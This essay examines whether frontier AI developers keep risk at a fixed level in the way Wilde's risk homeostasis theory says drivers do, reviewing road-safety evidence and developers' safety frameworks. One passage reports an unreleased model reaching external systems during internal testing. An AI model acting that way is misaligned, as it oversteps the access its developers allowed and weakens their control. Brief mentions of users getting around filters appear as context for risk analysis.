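# Do frontier AI developers hold to a fixed level of acceptable risk?

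## What does the claim say, and what would count against it?

Gerald Wilde, a professor at Queen's University in Canada, set out a theory of how people respond to danger in *The Theory of Risk Homeostasis* (1982). He argued that the rate of road accidents ultimately depends only on how much risk people on the roads are willing to accept, which he called the target risk. In his theory, if a car or a road gets safer but the target risk doesn't change, drivers go faster or pay less attention, and the accident rate gradually returns to its earlier level. "Homeostasis" is a term from biology for keeping something steady, as the body does with its temperature.

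*Accident Models* (2011), an entry in the International Labour Organization's safety encyclopaedia, illustrates the theory with an imaginary cigarette that carries half the risk of death of a present-day one but is otherwise identical. In this example, smokers who care about their health as much as before smoke twice as many, so the risk per smoker stays the same.

For the companies that train the most capable AI models, the claim is that when safeguards improve, the developer releases something more capable, or releases it more widely, until the remaining risk returns to its earlier level. Suppose a developer builds a better filter against requests for help with dangerous pathogens. If the claim is right, it will then release a model with more biological knowledge, or open to the public a model it had kept for vetted laboratories, rather than leave its plans unchanged and accept the lower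 risk. The claim also implies that when safeguards turn out to be worse than the developer thought, it will scale back its releases until risk falls to the same level again.

If developers do behave like this, work on safeguards leads to more capable systems but leaves the level of risk unchanged. Wilde similarly concluded that, in traffic, only measures that change how much risk people want to take make a lasting difference.

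### The basic terms

A frontier developer is a company, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, that trains AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. A California Assembly analysis of Senate Bill 53, the state's 2025 AI transparency bill, describes such companies by the extraordinary amount of computing power they use.

A safeguard lowers the harm that a model of given capability can do. The definition holds capability fixed because a developer can also lower risk through restraint, by building a weaker model or holding one back, and a developer that compensated for better safeguards would give up that restraint. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) distinguish security controls, which stop people from stealing the model and stop the model from copying itself out, from deployment measures, such as filters on users'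 requests and the model's answers. They add "assurance processes", which supply positive evidence of safety where the other measures fall short. Residual risk is the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place.

A frontier safety framework is a document in which a developer publishes its rules for handling dangerous capabilities. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Most frameworks contain capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the developer commits to stronger safeguards. One of Anthropic's, for example, is the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Nine of the twelve frameworks also state conditions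 for halting deployment, and eight do so for halting development. California now requires large developers to publish a framework and can fine them up to $1 million for each violation of it, although Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains unclear.

In a release decision, a developer chooses which model to release, when, to whom and with which safeguards. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards, assesses the residual risk and advises the company's leaders on whether to deploy the model.

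Whether the claim holds also depends on the unit over which risk is measured. Wilde's claim concerned accidents per hour on the road or per head of population, and he accepted that accidents per kilometre might fall. For a developer, the corresponding quantity is the total risk from its systems over a period such as a year. If a filter halves the risk of each conversation but the number of conversations doubles, that total stays the same. A company can then be right that each conversation is safer, while a critic is right that the total risk has not fallen.

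### A target and a ceiling

The ILO Encyclopaedia compares target risk to the setting on a thermostat. A thermostat heats a cold house and cools a hot one, and anyone who wants a lasting change in temperature has to change the setting. Similarly, in Wilde's theory, road users adjust their behaviour whenever they notice a gap, "in one direction or the other", between the risk they experience and the risk they accept. They take risks to arrive early or get more driving done, not for the sake of danger, and they pursue those aims as far as the accepted risk allows.

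A risk ceiling is weaker than a target. A developer with a ceiling must not exceed it, but the ceiling gives it no reason to take on more risk when it is below the limit. Similarly, a lift's weight limit prevents overloading but doesn't require the lift to be full.

The frameworks describe acceptable risk as a maximum. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic committed to using measures that would "keep risks below acceptable levels" before training or deploying a model capable of catastrophic harm. In its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI says that it does not deploy a model at its "High" capability threshold until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. Stelling and colleagues also mean a maximum when they ask whether a developer has defined its risk tolerance. Evidence of a homeostatic target would therefore have to come from developers' conduct rather than their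 written policies.

A developer's conduct can be misleading, though. If it always wants more capability but has a ceiling on risk, it will stay close to the ceiling most of the time, and from outside its risk will look as steady as if it had a target. An economic model of the developer's choices can even produce constant risk with no set level at all. Reducing excessive risk doesn't distinguish a target from a ceiling either, because both require it. The informative case is when a safeguard takes risk well below the limit. If the developer leaves it there despite having a stronger model ready to release, then the limit was only a ceiling.

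### Measuring how much of a gain is lost

People can also spend part of a safety gain and keep the rest. The general name for riskier behaviour in response to a safety gain, whatever its size, is risk compensation; Hedlund, in a review of the subject for injury-prevention workers, describes the hypothesis as one on which people "use up" the additional safety. The offset share measures how much of it they use up:

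*offset share = 1 − (actual fall in risk ÷ fall expected with behaviour unchanged)*

In an example with invented numbers, a developer's systems carry a 1.0% risk of catastrophe per year. A new safeguard would halve this to 0.5% if the developer changed nothing else, so the expected fall is 0.5 percentage points. The developer then releases a stronger model, and risk settles at 0.8%. The actual fall is 0.2 points, which is 0.4 of the expected fall. The offset share, the part of the expected fall cancelled by the stronger model, is therefore 1 − 0.4 = 0.6.

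If risk had settled at 0.5%, the offset share would have been 0, and at 1.0% it would have been 1. At 1.2% it would have been 1.4, so the safeguard would have left the world less safe than before. The share can also be negative if the developer becomes more cautious at the same time.

The same arithmetic applies when a safeguard fails and risk rises. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that users find a way around a filter, which would raise risk from 1.0% to 2.0% if the developer did nothing. The developer withdraws some features, and risk ends at 1.3%. The developer has then offset 70% of the increase.

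Homeostasis is the special case in which the offset share is about 1 in both directions. This is a much stronger claim than compensation, but evidence of compensation is often mistaken for evidence of homeostasis. In road safety, where the argument began, researchers have documented plenty of compensation, but there is far less agreement that it is complete.

### Five accounts of how developers behave

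The fixed target has four rivals. The mildest is partial compensation, on which developers spend some of each safety gain and keep the rest.

On another account, developers have no fixed level. They weigh risk against benefit case by case and accept whatever risk comes with the best tradeoff. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* describes a version of this. A developer will give up only a limited amount of usefulness for safety, its "safety budget", and better safety techniques provide more safety for the same loss of usefulness. One kind of developer in this analysis is reasonable but rushed. It would like to go slower but thinks it would be disastrous to let a competitor that is a year behind catch up. Another kind cares less about the risk and responds to pressure from staff, regulators or the public. This second kind weighs how safe it looks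 to the people applying the pressure, so it would probably react more strongly to a public failure than to an equally dangerous one that nobody outside has noticed.

Wilde's theory is closer to this account than it first appears, because his target level of risk itself results from weighing the costs and benefits of cautious and risky behaviour, and it changes when they do. But he denies that better brakes or wider roads change it. For developers, then, a fixed target differs from plain weighing mainly in whether the accepted level of risk stays the same when safeguards improve. A developer that only weighs costs and benefits has no reason to keep it the same, and might use better safeguards to gain more safety, more capability or some of each.

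Alternatively, risk may not constrain release at all. Money, computing power and the state of the technology may set the pace, and the developer would ship the same models on the same dates whatever the risk. This account is the least flattering to developers but the most encouraging about safeguards. If risk was not restraining a developer, better safeguards will not lead it to release models more freely, so their full safety benefit remains.

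The last possibility is a gradual rise in the risk that developers accept. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, from the AI policy research centre GovAI, describes how this could happen. Some developers have begun to assess marginal risk, the risk that their system adds given the systems that rivals already offer. Their frameworks let them lower their mitigations if a rival releases a similar model with weaker ones. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's April 2025 framework covers the case where a rival releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". Each such step adds little risk when the developer measures it against the step before. GovAI warns of a "boiling frog" effect, in which these small increases go unnoticed and accumulate. It also warns that the rise could be sudden, if one defector leads many companies to lower their mitigations at once.

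Periods without incidents could have a similar effect. *Assessing Willingness to Engage in Risky Driving Behaviour Using Naturalistic Driving Footage* discusses how young drivers who speed without a crash or penalty can learn that speeding is acceptable and become more willing to take the risk.

| Account | After a safety gain | After a safety failure | After a rival's release | After a long run without accidents |
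|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed target | Risk returns to the old level; offset share about 1 | Developer pulls back until risk is down to the old level | No change in the risk it accepts from its own systems | Bolder releases only if its estimate of the risk has fallen |
| Partial compensation | Risk falls, by less than expected; offset share between 0 and 1 | Some restraint; risk stays above the old level | No clear prediction | Somewhat bolder releases |
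| Weighing risk against benefit | Any offset share, varying with the value of the next model | Restraint if delay is cheap, little if it is costly | More risk accepted if falling behind is costly | Bolder releases as the estimate falls, with no level to return to |
| Risk does not constrain release | Plans unchanged; offset share 0 | Plans unchanged; risk rises in full | Faster release for commercial reasons only | No change |
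| Gradual rise | Risk returns to the old level and later passes it | Restraint is brief, or the higher risk becomes normal | Accepted risk steps up towards the rival's | Accepted risk creeps up |

Several of these predictions are similar, especially those in the last column. After years without a disaster, a developer with a fixed target may reasonably conclude that its systems were safer than it feared, and release systems less cautiously until its estimated risk is back at the target. A developer whose standards are slipping will also release less cautiously, but its estimated risk rises above the old level and it goes ahead anyway, whereas the first developer's estimate falls and then returns to the target.

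The accounts also need not hold for everyone. *Methodological issues in testing the hypothesis of risk compensation* (1997) notes that not everyone subject to a safety measure will necessarily compensate for it. One developer may take more risk as its safety improves while another does not, or the same developer may treat biological and cyber risks differently. An average across these cases would not accurately describe any of them.

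Three kinds of observation would count against a fixed target. A developer might repeatedly improve safety without taking on more risk in return, even though it could. It might carry on as planned after learning that its safeguards were worse than it had thought. Or the risk it accepted might vary widely from one release to the next, or trend upwards. To support a fixed target, the evidence would have to show risk returning to roughly the same level both after safety improved and after it got worse.

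### Why the test is hard

Developers were training stronger models before any particular safeguard existed, so a stronger model that follows a better safeguard may not be a result of it. In the invented example, where risk went from 1.0% to 0.8%, suppose the developer would have released the stronger model in any case. That model would have brought risk to 1.6% without the safeguard, which halved it to 0.8%. Because the safeguard changed nobody's behaviour, it had its full effect and the true offset share is 0. The published record would still look identical to the one that gave 0.6. Telling the two cases apart requires knowing what the developer would have done without the safeguard, and the best evidence for that is indirect, such as a finished model that the developer held back until a particular safeguard was ready.

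Developers are better subjects than drivers for testing this claim in one respect. People can only compensate for safety improvements they notice. According to *Societal perspectives on risk awareness and risk competence*, better brakes encourage faster driving, but a shatterproof windscreen does not. A developer builds and tests its own safeguards, so it usually knows when they improve safety, though it may misjudge by how much.

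Measuring risk is a worse problem. On the roads, crashes provide steady feedback, which in Wilde's theory corrects people's mistakes about how dangerous driving is. AI catastrophes don't provide steady feedback, so a developer has to rely on its own estimate of the risk. If that estimate is consistently too low, the actual risk can settle above the developer's target. A developer could hold its *estimated* risk constant while the actual risk was several times higher, or was rising.

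That estimate comes from the developer being tested, and it rests partly on judgement. Anthropic wrote of its model Claude Opus 4.6 that confidently ruling out one capability threshold was becoming increasingly difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Staff who know the limit may also, without being dishonest, resolve their doubts in ways that put the estimate just below it. Risk would then look homeostatic even though the developer was not holding actual risk at a fixed level.

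Some outside checks exist. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provides for external review of its Risk Reports, the assessments of overall risk from its models that the company publishes every three to six months. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi interprets the reports' key aim as candour about overall risk, including when a model is dangerous in absolute terms but adds little to what rivals already offer. METR reviewed one section of the February 2026 report, on automated research. This review is useful, but it covers only one developer and part of its risk. Redwood Research is pessimistic about risk assessment more generally. It expects that if regulation ever requires developers to show that risk is below some threshold, the accuracy of the assessment will be a bigger problem than the threshold itself.

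Developers mostly do not state the level of risk they accept. All twelve companies in the study by Stelling and colleagues scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance, often because they rely on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. When a developer states no tolerance, outsiders have to infer the accepted level from its choice of safeguards.

If the target is inferred from whatever level of risk people turn out to run, then they always run their target, a problem that critics of Wilde's theory know well. Risk that stays level confirms the theory, and when risk falls, a defender can say that the target fell. Wilde (1986), in *Notes on the Interpretation of Traffic Accident Data*, answered a critic who believed that seven cases refuted the theory by arguing, among other things, that some of the data were "not inconsistent" with it. He may have been right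 about those data, but evidence that merely fails to contradict a theory gives it little support. Hoyes, Stanton and Taylor, in *Risk homeostasis theory*, were sympathetic to Wilde and thought their own driving-simulator results supported him. But they conceded that the theory allows the first response to a safety change to be too small, too large or exactly right, so that in the short term "any finding could have been reconciled with RHT". They also pointed out that comparing behaviour before and after a safety measure shows only the consequences of the measure. It cannot show that people have a target, or that a change in incentives would move it.

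The remedy is to specify the hypothesis before looking at the record. The level of acceptable risk has to come from something other than the behaviour it is meant to explain, such as a published threshold or an earlier risk estimate. The time allowed for risk to return to it also needs a limit, since Wilde's process can take months or years on the roads and a defender of the hypothesis can always ask for longer. For a developer, the next two major releases might be a fair window. Anyone who says that the level has changed should be able to identify the cause, such as a new competitor or a new law, without relying on the change in risk itself.

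Even then, a single episode will seldom settle much. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that in August 2026 OpenAI paused its largest planned training run of one kind after an unreleased model had reached external systems during internal testing. The pause counts against the view that risk never constrains a developer, at least in training. But a fixed target, a ceiling, or a judgement that this run was not worth the danger that month would each explain it. To tell these apart, one would need to know how much risk OpenAI accepted when it restarted the run.

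## Does the theory hold for the individuals it was made for?

Wilde developed his theory mainly from road accidents, and researchers have tested it most on the roads. Drivers are a favourable case for it because they choose their own speed from moment to moment, they can feel how well a car brakes, and crashes are common enough to count. If safety measures regularly make roads safer even after drivers adjust to them, then people don't generally compensate completely, and anyone who expects companies to do so needs a separate argument.

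### How the target produces the accident rate

In Wilde's theory, four expectations set a driver's target risk, namely the benefits and drawbacks of risky behaviour and those of safe behaviour. Risky behaviour can save time or relieve boredom, but it can also lead to speeding tickets and repairs. Safe behaviour can bring insurance discounts and a reputation for responsibility, but it can also mean an uncomfortable seat belt, lost time and being called a coward. The target is the level of risk at which the driver expects the best overall balance of the four. It is normally above zero, because a driver can avoid all risk on the road only by not driving.

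Drivers keep comparing the risk they think they are running with this target, and change how fast, how carefully and how much they drive to close any gap. Each choice carries some chance of a crash, and together these choices produce the country's accident toll for the year. The toll then affects how dangerous the survivors think driving is, usually after a delay, and they adjust their driving again.

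Suppose engineers straighten a dangerous bend. Drivers guess how much safer it has become and speed up accordingly. If they overestimate the improvement, accidents rise above the old level until they notice and slow down; if they underestimate it, accidents stay below that level until they discover that they can go faster. The ILO Encyclopaedia explains that such errors make the accident rate fluctuate without changing its long-run average. Better driving skills don't change the average either, because drivers use them to go faster.

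Wilde could accept that cars and roads had improved enormously, because his theory predicts a constant accident rate per hour or per head, not per kilometre. He thought people had used these improvements to travel further and faster, and he pointed out that North America had about as many road deaths per head in 1996 as in 1923. He attributed much of the year-to-year variation in deaths to the economy. In *Risk homeostasis theory and its promise for improved safety*, he presented evidence that road deaths per head in seven countries followed economic ups and downs, and argued that people accept more risk when driving brings them more money and pleasure. But people also drive more in a boom, so deaths per head would probably rise even if nobody had a target level of risk.

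To reduce accidents permanently, Wilde wanted to change the four expectations. He preferred rewarding people for avoiding accidents to punishing unsafe behaviour, because he thought punishment caused resentment and could never cover every kind of unsafe behaviour. Most of his evidence comes from workplaces. The ILO Encyclopaedia cites a review of more than 120 evaluations of accident-prevention programmes, in which incentives and recognition generally worked better than engineering improvements or careful selection of staff. Wilde also described incentive schemes at two mines, where the benefits showed no sign of fading, and one in the resort hotel business, which saved about $23 for every dollar it cost. The known drawback is that workers hide minor injuries to keep their bonus, though Wilde noted that deaths are harder to hide.

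These results are good evidence for safety bonuses but weak evidence for homeostasis, because anyone who believes that people respond to rewards would expect the same results. The distinctive claim of Wilde's theory is that engineering improvements alone do not lower the accident rate in the long run.

### Sweden and the Munich taxis

When Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right in 1967, deaths and injuries per head immediately fell sharply. *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety* (Vrolix, 2006), a review of the research for a Flemish road-safety centre, reports that accident rates returned to their previous level within a year. In other accounts, deaths took eighteen months or two years to do so. Iceland had a similar fall when it made the same change. Wilde's explanation is that drivers overestimated how much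 more dangerous the roads had become, drove very carefully, and relaxed as they learned the truth.

The less serious accidents are harder to interpret. By one account, motor insurance claims fell by 40% and returned to normal over the next six weeks. But according to a monograph on the switch, total accidents in the first two months were about average, while fatal accidents were far below average.

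The Swedish case shows that people drive more carefully when they believe the danger has increased, but it is weaker evidence that they have a target level of risk. Any extra danger came from unfamiliarity, and once drivers were used to the right-hand side, they had much the same cars and roads as before. Almost any theory of driving would predict that accidents then return to their earlier rate. Homeostasis makes a distinctive prediction only when the roads become safer or more dangerous and stay that way.

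An experiment with taxis in Munich meets that condition. Researchers randomly assigned drivers to otherwise identical cars with or without anti-lock brakes, which stop the wheels from locking so that the driver can steer while braking hard. An earlier analysis of German crashes had predicted that fitting these brakes to every car would prevent 10 to 15% of severe crashes. In the taxi fleet, the cars with anti-lock brakes had slightly more accidents than the others, but the difference was not statistically significant. Drivers with anti-lock brakes went faster, took corners more sharply, kept to their lanes less accurately and were more often in situations where somebody had to act quickly to avoid a collision. In Oslo, Sagberg and colleagues filmed taxis on the way to and from the airport and found that those with anti-lock brakes followed 2.2 seconds behind the car in front, compared with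 2.8 seconds for those without.

This is the best evidence for Wilde's theory, but it does not show complete compensation. Even if the brakes had prevented a tenth of the crashes, the study could have missed it, since a study can show only that an effect is smaller than some amount, not that it is zero. The harm also depends on how severe the crashes are. Science Serving Society's *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* (1991), a book chapter by the traffic-safety researcher Leonard Evans, notes that the crashes the brakes seemed to cause were less severe than those they prevented, so harm probably fell, though by less than expected. However, a later analysis of the same company's accidents found no difference in severity.

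Larger studies of anti-lock brakes gave similar results. In Australian police data from 1987 to 1998, cars with the brakes had fewer collisions with other vehicles but about 36% more crashes in which the car ran off the road, and the net change was zero. Riskier driving may not explain all of this offset. Evans and Gerrish studied crashes between two vehicles in five American states and found that, on wet roads, cars with anti-lock brakes were 32% less likely to hit the car ahead but 30% more likely to be hit from behind. A car that stops in a shorter distance than the one following it is more likely to be hit from behind, even if its driver is as careful as before.

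### Peltzman's complete offset

Seven years before Wilde's paper, the Chicago economist Sam Peltzman had reached a similar conclusion by a different method. In the 1960s, the United States had made seat belts, padded instrument panels, energy-absorbing steering columns and other safety equipment compulsory. Peltzman (1975) used accident data from before the rules to project how many people would have died without them, then compared this with the actual number. He found that regulation had not lowered the death rate. Fewer car occupants were dying than he projected, but more pedestrians were, and he called the offset "virtually complete". Accidents that damaged only property had also increased.

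Peltzman reasoned that safety equipment makes fast or careless driving less risky, so drivers will do more of it, but his theory doesn't predict how much more. He found in his data that this change in driving completely offset the equipment's safety benefit, a result that Wilde's theory requires and Peltzman's does not.

Later studies contradicted this result. Leon Robertson reanalysed the data in 1977 and found numerous errors, and Peltzman's model could not predict death rates even for the years before regulation. *Give PrEP a chance* (2019), a critique of the use of risk compensation in HIV prevention, describes Peltzman's results as "proven to be erroneous". Crandall and Graham (1984) repeated the analysis with data up to 1981 and included factors that Peltzman had left out, such as the weight of cars and the share of driving on rural roads. They found some extra deaths among pedestrians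 and cyclists, but far too few to offset the lives saved inside cars.

### Seat belts and the long decline in road deaths

Seat belts are a useful test because many places made them compulsory on a known date, often while a neighbour did not. When the Canadian province of Newfoundland began to enforce a seat-belt law, belt use rose from 16% to 77%, while it hardly changed in Nova Scotia, which had no such law. Before and after enforcement began, researchers in both provinces recorded how fast drivers went, whether they stopped at amber lights, how they turned left across oncoming traffic and how closely they followed other vehicles. The changes were similar in the two provinces, except that Newfoundland's newly belted drivers went more slowly on expressways.

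The Newfoundland comparison is persuasive because Nova Scotia shows how driving would probably have changed without a law. Two later American studies, which used statistics rather than roadside observation, agree with it. The first, from 2003, found no evidence that wearing belts more often significantly changed how people drove, and concluded that belt laws clearly reduce deaths. The second, from 2007, covered 1985 to 2002 and found lower death rates where more people wore belts, including among pedestrians and others outside the car. This is the opposite of what Peltzman reported.

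Some drivers probably do respond to belts, though the response is too small to show up in most national figures and nowhere near large enough to cancel the benefit. After Britain made belts compulsory in 1983, Harvey and Durbin estimated that casualties among car drivers fell by 23%, while deaths rose by 7.8% for pedestrians and 13.4% for cyclists. They did not rule out other causes. Janssen (1994) tested individual drivers on a 105-kilometre motorway route in the Netherlands. People who didn't normally wear a belt drove faster when he made them put one on, and in a follow-up they also tended to drive closer to the car in front.

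The long-run figures count against Wilde even on the measure he preferred. American road deaths per head fell by more than half between the start of safety regulation in the 1960s and 2012. Wilde missed much of this fall because he compared only two years, 1923 and 1996, and the second was too early. A defender can reply that Americans became less willing to accept risk over those decades, perhaps because they grew richer or older. But that does not fit well with Wilde's view that people accept more risk in prosperous times.

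Wilde also applied the theory to medicine bottles, arguing that childproof caps had failed because parents became careless with the "safer" bottles. In Canada, deaths from poisoning among the young fell by 47% in the 35 years after 1962, and one early American study credited child-resistant packaging with saving more than 700 children's lives. Deaths from other kinds of injury in Canada fell by about as much over the same period, so the caps may not explain the Canadian decline. Still, the decline is hard to reconcile with Wilde's claim that accidental poisonings became more frequent, unless the additional cases were mostly mild.

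### The argument between Evans and Wilde

Evans, Wilde's most persistent critic, compared the theory with a wide range of accident figures in *Risk Homeostasis Theory and Traffic Accident Data* (1986) and concluded that all of them were incompatible with it. He accepted that drivers can cancel a safety gain completely, but found this "not particularly common".

His 1991 chapter gathered 24 cases in which somebody had changed the traffic system and the actual effect on safety could be set against the effect that engineers would expect if nobody changed their behaviour. He wrote the relation as:

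*actual change in safety = (1 + f) × expected change in safety*

Here *f*, the offset share with the sign reversed, measures how road users react. If homeostasis holds, *f* is always −1. Evans thought the data were usually too uncertain for an exact figure, but the cases he collected range from no reaction to reactions that made people less safe.

| Change | What road users did | Approximate offset share |
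|---|---|---|
| Side-guard beams in car doors | Most never knew the beams were there | 0 |
| Compulsory seat belts | Little or no change in driving | Between −0.2 and 0.1 |
| Studded tyres in Sweden | Took a bend faster, but still with a bigger safety margin | Between 0 and 1 |
| A car with stronger acceleration | Pulled out into gaps 0.37 seconds shorter, when the car had gained them 0.50 seconds | 0.7 of the safety margin |
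| Anti-lock brakes in Munich | Drove faster and less carefully | About 1 for the number of crashes, possibly less for harm |
| Painted pedestrian crossings | Apparently relied on the paint and took less care | Above 1 |

The painted crossings are the most striking case. Over five years, cars hit 177 pedestrians at 400 painted crossings and 31 at 400 unpainted ones. More people used the painted ones, but the rate per person crossing was still about twice as high. Evans inferred that the paint gave pedestrians a sense of security while drivers approached no more carefully than before. (Another possibility is that engineers painted the crossings that were already the most dangerous.)

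Because the results varied so much, Evans thought homeostasis needed no further discussion, and he compared a journal's special issue on the subject to one on whether the earth is flat. The comparison is harsh, but he is right that a theory that requires the same outcome every time fails if the outcome is usually something else. Shannon (1986), in *Road-accident data*, described problems with an analysis of American accidents that Wilde had offered in support of the theory, and examined comparable British figures, which Evans also counts as a refutation.

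In his 1986 reply, Wilde went through the seven cases in Evans's paper. He wrote that one was in error, another ignored changes in the economy, another failed to allow for how much people were exposed to traffic, and another relied on guesswork. He also thought that Evans had misunderstood what target risk means. But he conceded that "refuting a 'refutation'" does not make a theory valid, and he reasonably asked for controlled field experiments in place of old accident records that people could argue about forever. The Munich study was such an experiment, and it gave one of the better results for his theory. The comparison of Newfoundland with Nova Scotia, which had a control group but was not randomised, gave evidence against it.

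A driving-simulator experiment from 1994 supports Wilde more than his critics. Thirteen men and eleven women each drove four ten-minute sessions, with fines for breaking either a high or a low speed limit and a penalty of either fifty cents or two dollars for each accident. Wilde's theory predicts that a heavier accident penalty will reduce crashes, because it lowers people's target level of risk, and that changing the speed limit will not affect crashes. Both predictions came true. People drove faster with the higher limit but had no more accidents, and they had fewer accidents with the heavier penalty without driving more slowly. The design is ingenious because it changes the supposed target separately from everything else. But 24 people may be too few to detect a modest effect of the speed limit, and somebody who stands to lose two dollars might not behave like somebody who could die.

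The argument over risk homeostasis continued for years. In a 1998 rebuttal, O'Neill and Williams wrote that the theory was "almost entirely lacking in empirical support". They also accused Wilde of citing evidence selectively. He had cited an article claiming that people drove cars with airbags so aggressively that they cancelled the benefit to themselves, but had left out the many studies in which airbags significantly reduced drivers' deaths. Wilde, Robertson and Pless set out the cases for and against the theory in *Does risk homoeostasis theory have implications for road safety*. Wilde argued that when engineers make one stretch of road safer, accidents may increase somewhere else.

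This last argument shows why critics say that nobody can refute the theory. If deaths fall on one road, defenders can say that they may have moved to another, and if deaths fall on every road, that people may have taken up some other dangerous activity. One defence of the theory suggests that motorcyclists protected by helmets might turn to skydiving. Evans complained that homeostasis had become a "moving nebulous target". The geographer John Adams partly agreed, although he believed that compensation was widespread and often underestimated. In *Risk homeostasis and the purpose of safety regulation*, he called the theory "plausible but untestable", because nobody can measure target risk and no index covers every kind of accidental loss.

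Psychologists have since tried to measure something like a personal target. *Behind the Wheel of a Truck Simulator* (2026) uses the Vienna Risk-Taking Test, which its developers based on Wilde's theory. People watch 24 traffic situations twice each, and on the second viewing they press a key at the point where they would no longer attempt the manoeuvre. The study describes the theory as debated but says there is some empirical support for its core premise, that drivers compare the risk they face with a personal standard. The test partly answers Adams, since it measures the standard separately from accidents. It can't show that a country's accident rate returns to that standard after the roads improve, the part of the theory that most of the evidence contradicts.

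### When people compensate strongly

Partial compensation has held up much better than homeostasis in this debate. Even Evans thought it was "beyond reasonable dispute" that road users often react to safety changes. Where researchers have found compensation, it has generally cancelled less than half of a safety measure's direct effect.

The amount of compensation varies a great deal, though, partly in predictable ways. Hedlund, as summarised by Vrolix, names four conditions that make people likely to compensate: they can easily notice the safety measure, it affects how they feel or how well they can do the task, they have something to gain by changing their behaviour, and nobody is controlling that behaviour closely. Good brakes meet all four, because drivers feel them at every stop and can use them to arrive earlier, while a beam hidden inside a door meets almost none.

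Several researchers have found that drivers compensate more for measures that prevent crashes, such as better brakes or studded tyres, than for measures that make a crash less harmful, such as airbags. Evans suggested that this is because the chance of dying on any one trip is so small and abstract that reducing it further has little effect on behaviour, whereas people respond readily to small consequences that happen often. In his example, the prospect of a $20 fine does more to control drivers' speed than the link between speed and death.

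Skydiving may be a case of strong compensation. Parachutes have become far more reliable, and many jumpers now carry devices that open a parachute automatically, yet the number of deaths per participant has stayed roughly constant. The main reason seems to be that many skydivers switched to high-performance canopies, which fly much faster and have led to more deaths on landing. Skydivers fit Hedlund's conditions well, since they know their equipment, enjoy the speed and are largely free to choose. They are also the closest parallel to the claim about AI developers, because they used their extra safety to move to a more powerful product. But a roughly constant death rate doesn't prove that they were aiming for one. They may simply have wanted faster canopies, and the added landing deaths may happen to have roughly matched the deaths that better equipment prevented.

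In other sports the effect is small or absent. In a French randomised trial with 587 cyclists, helmets made no difference to women's speed, but men rode 2.4 kilometres an hour faster with one. The researchers thought this was unlikely to cancel the protection. In a Canadian survey of 1,779 adult skiers and snowboarders, those with helmets reported going more slowly and challenging themselves less. Careful people may be the ones who buy helmets, though, so the survey doesn't show that helmets make people careful. The evidence from HIV prevention is mixed. Some researchers blame compensation for the disappointing results of condom programmes, but a review of 15 studies found that circumcision, which lowers the risk of infection, did not lead men who have sex with men to use condoms less or have more partners.

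Sometimes one precaution even leads to another. *The safer you feel, the less safely you might behave* (de la Garza, Geller and Hasanzadeh, 2023) describes a study from early in the COVID-19 pandemic, in which people who wore masks outdoors where no rule required it also kept further away from others than people without masks. The paper's explanation is that the mask-wearers had chosen to take a precaution and carried on in the same spirit. It warns that imposed rules can have the opposite effect, because people who resent losing a choice look for ways to get it back. The mask study can't establish by itself that one precaution leads to another, since cautious people would probably have worn a mask and kept their distance anyway.

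### From drivers to companies

No study seems to have followed a set of firms after they adopted safer equipment and measured whether they ran it harder until their accident rate returned to its previous level. The workplace evidence is about individuals. Wilde's examples from mines and hotels show that workers respond to rewards, which is little evidence of how a board of directors would use a safety improvement. Any prediction about developers therefore has to rely on comparing their situation with that of drivers.

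By Hedlund's conditions, a developer should compensate a good deal. It knows about its own safeguards, and a better safeguard can let it release a model that would otherwise be too dangerous. It also has a lot to gain from the release, and outsiders have only loose control over its decisions. But the conditions only describe when compensation is likely, and only skydivers and drivers with anti-lock brakes have come close to a complete offset.

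*Do Safety Measures Really Work*, an examination of Wilde's theory of risk homeostasis, lists four assumptions behind it: that people have a simple idea of their accident risk, that they notice every change in it, that they can compensate completely over time, and that nothing can discourage or prevent them from doing so. Developers may meet most of these assumptions less well than drivers do. Their risk combines very different dangers, from cyberattacks to biological weapons, and has no simple overall measure. They may also be unable to compensate completely for a time. A driver with better brakes can drive faster the same day, but a developer whose safeguards suddenly improve may have no stronger model to release. And a company, unlike most drivers, has staff, investors, insurers and regulators who can object to its taking more risk.

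Developers differ from individual drivers most in that they get almost no feedback about catastrophes. Drivers rarely crash either, but they have near misses and hear about other people's accidents. A developer may go for years without a catastrophe whether the yearly risk is 0.1% or 2%, so the link in Wilde's model from accidents back to perceived risk is largely missing for developers.

Developers do get frequent feedback about smaller problems, such as users getting around a filter, embarrassing answers and complaints that a model refuses too much. If Evans is right that frequent small consequences affect behaviour more than rare terrible ones, a developer may adjust quickly to these problems and only weakly to the risk of catastrophe. It would then compensate heavily for a safeguard that prevents everyday trouble, and much less for one that matters only in a disaster. This is speculative,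 because a company, unlike most drivers, can commission a formal risk assessment. But it would be encouraging for work on preventing catastrophes, just as seat belts have been more effective because drivers hardly change their behaviour when they wear one.

According to Vrolix's review, Wilde's claim is about the accident rate of a whole population of drivers and does not transfer easily to a single person. One driver's recklessness and another's caution average out among millions of people, but the same may not happen among a few frontier developers, where a single company that ignores its limits could determine most of the total risk.

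Finally, drivers who take more risk usually put themselves in danger. Wilde's target level of risk depends on this, because the consequences that keep it down, such as repairs, fines and injury, fall on the driver. Most victims of a catastrophe caused by an AI system would be outside the company that developed it. The developer would suffer too, but a level of risk based on its own gains and losses could be much higher than the public would accept.

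## Could a developer end up at constant risk without aiming at it?

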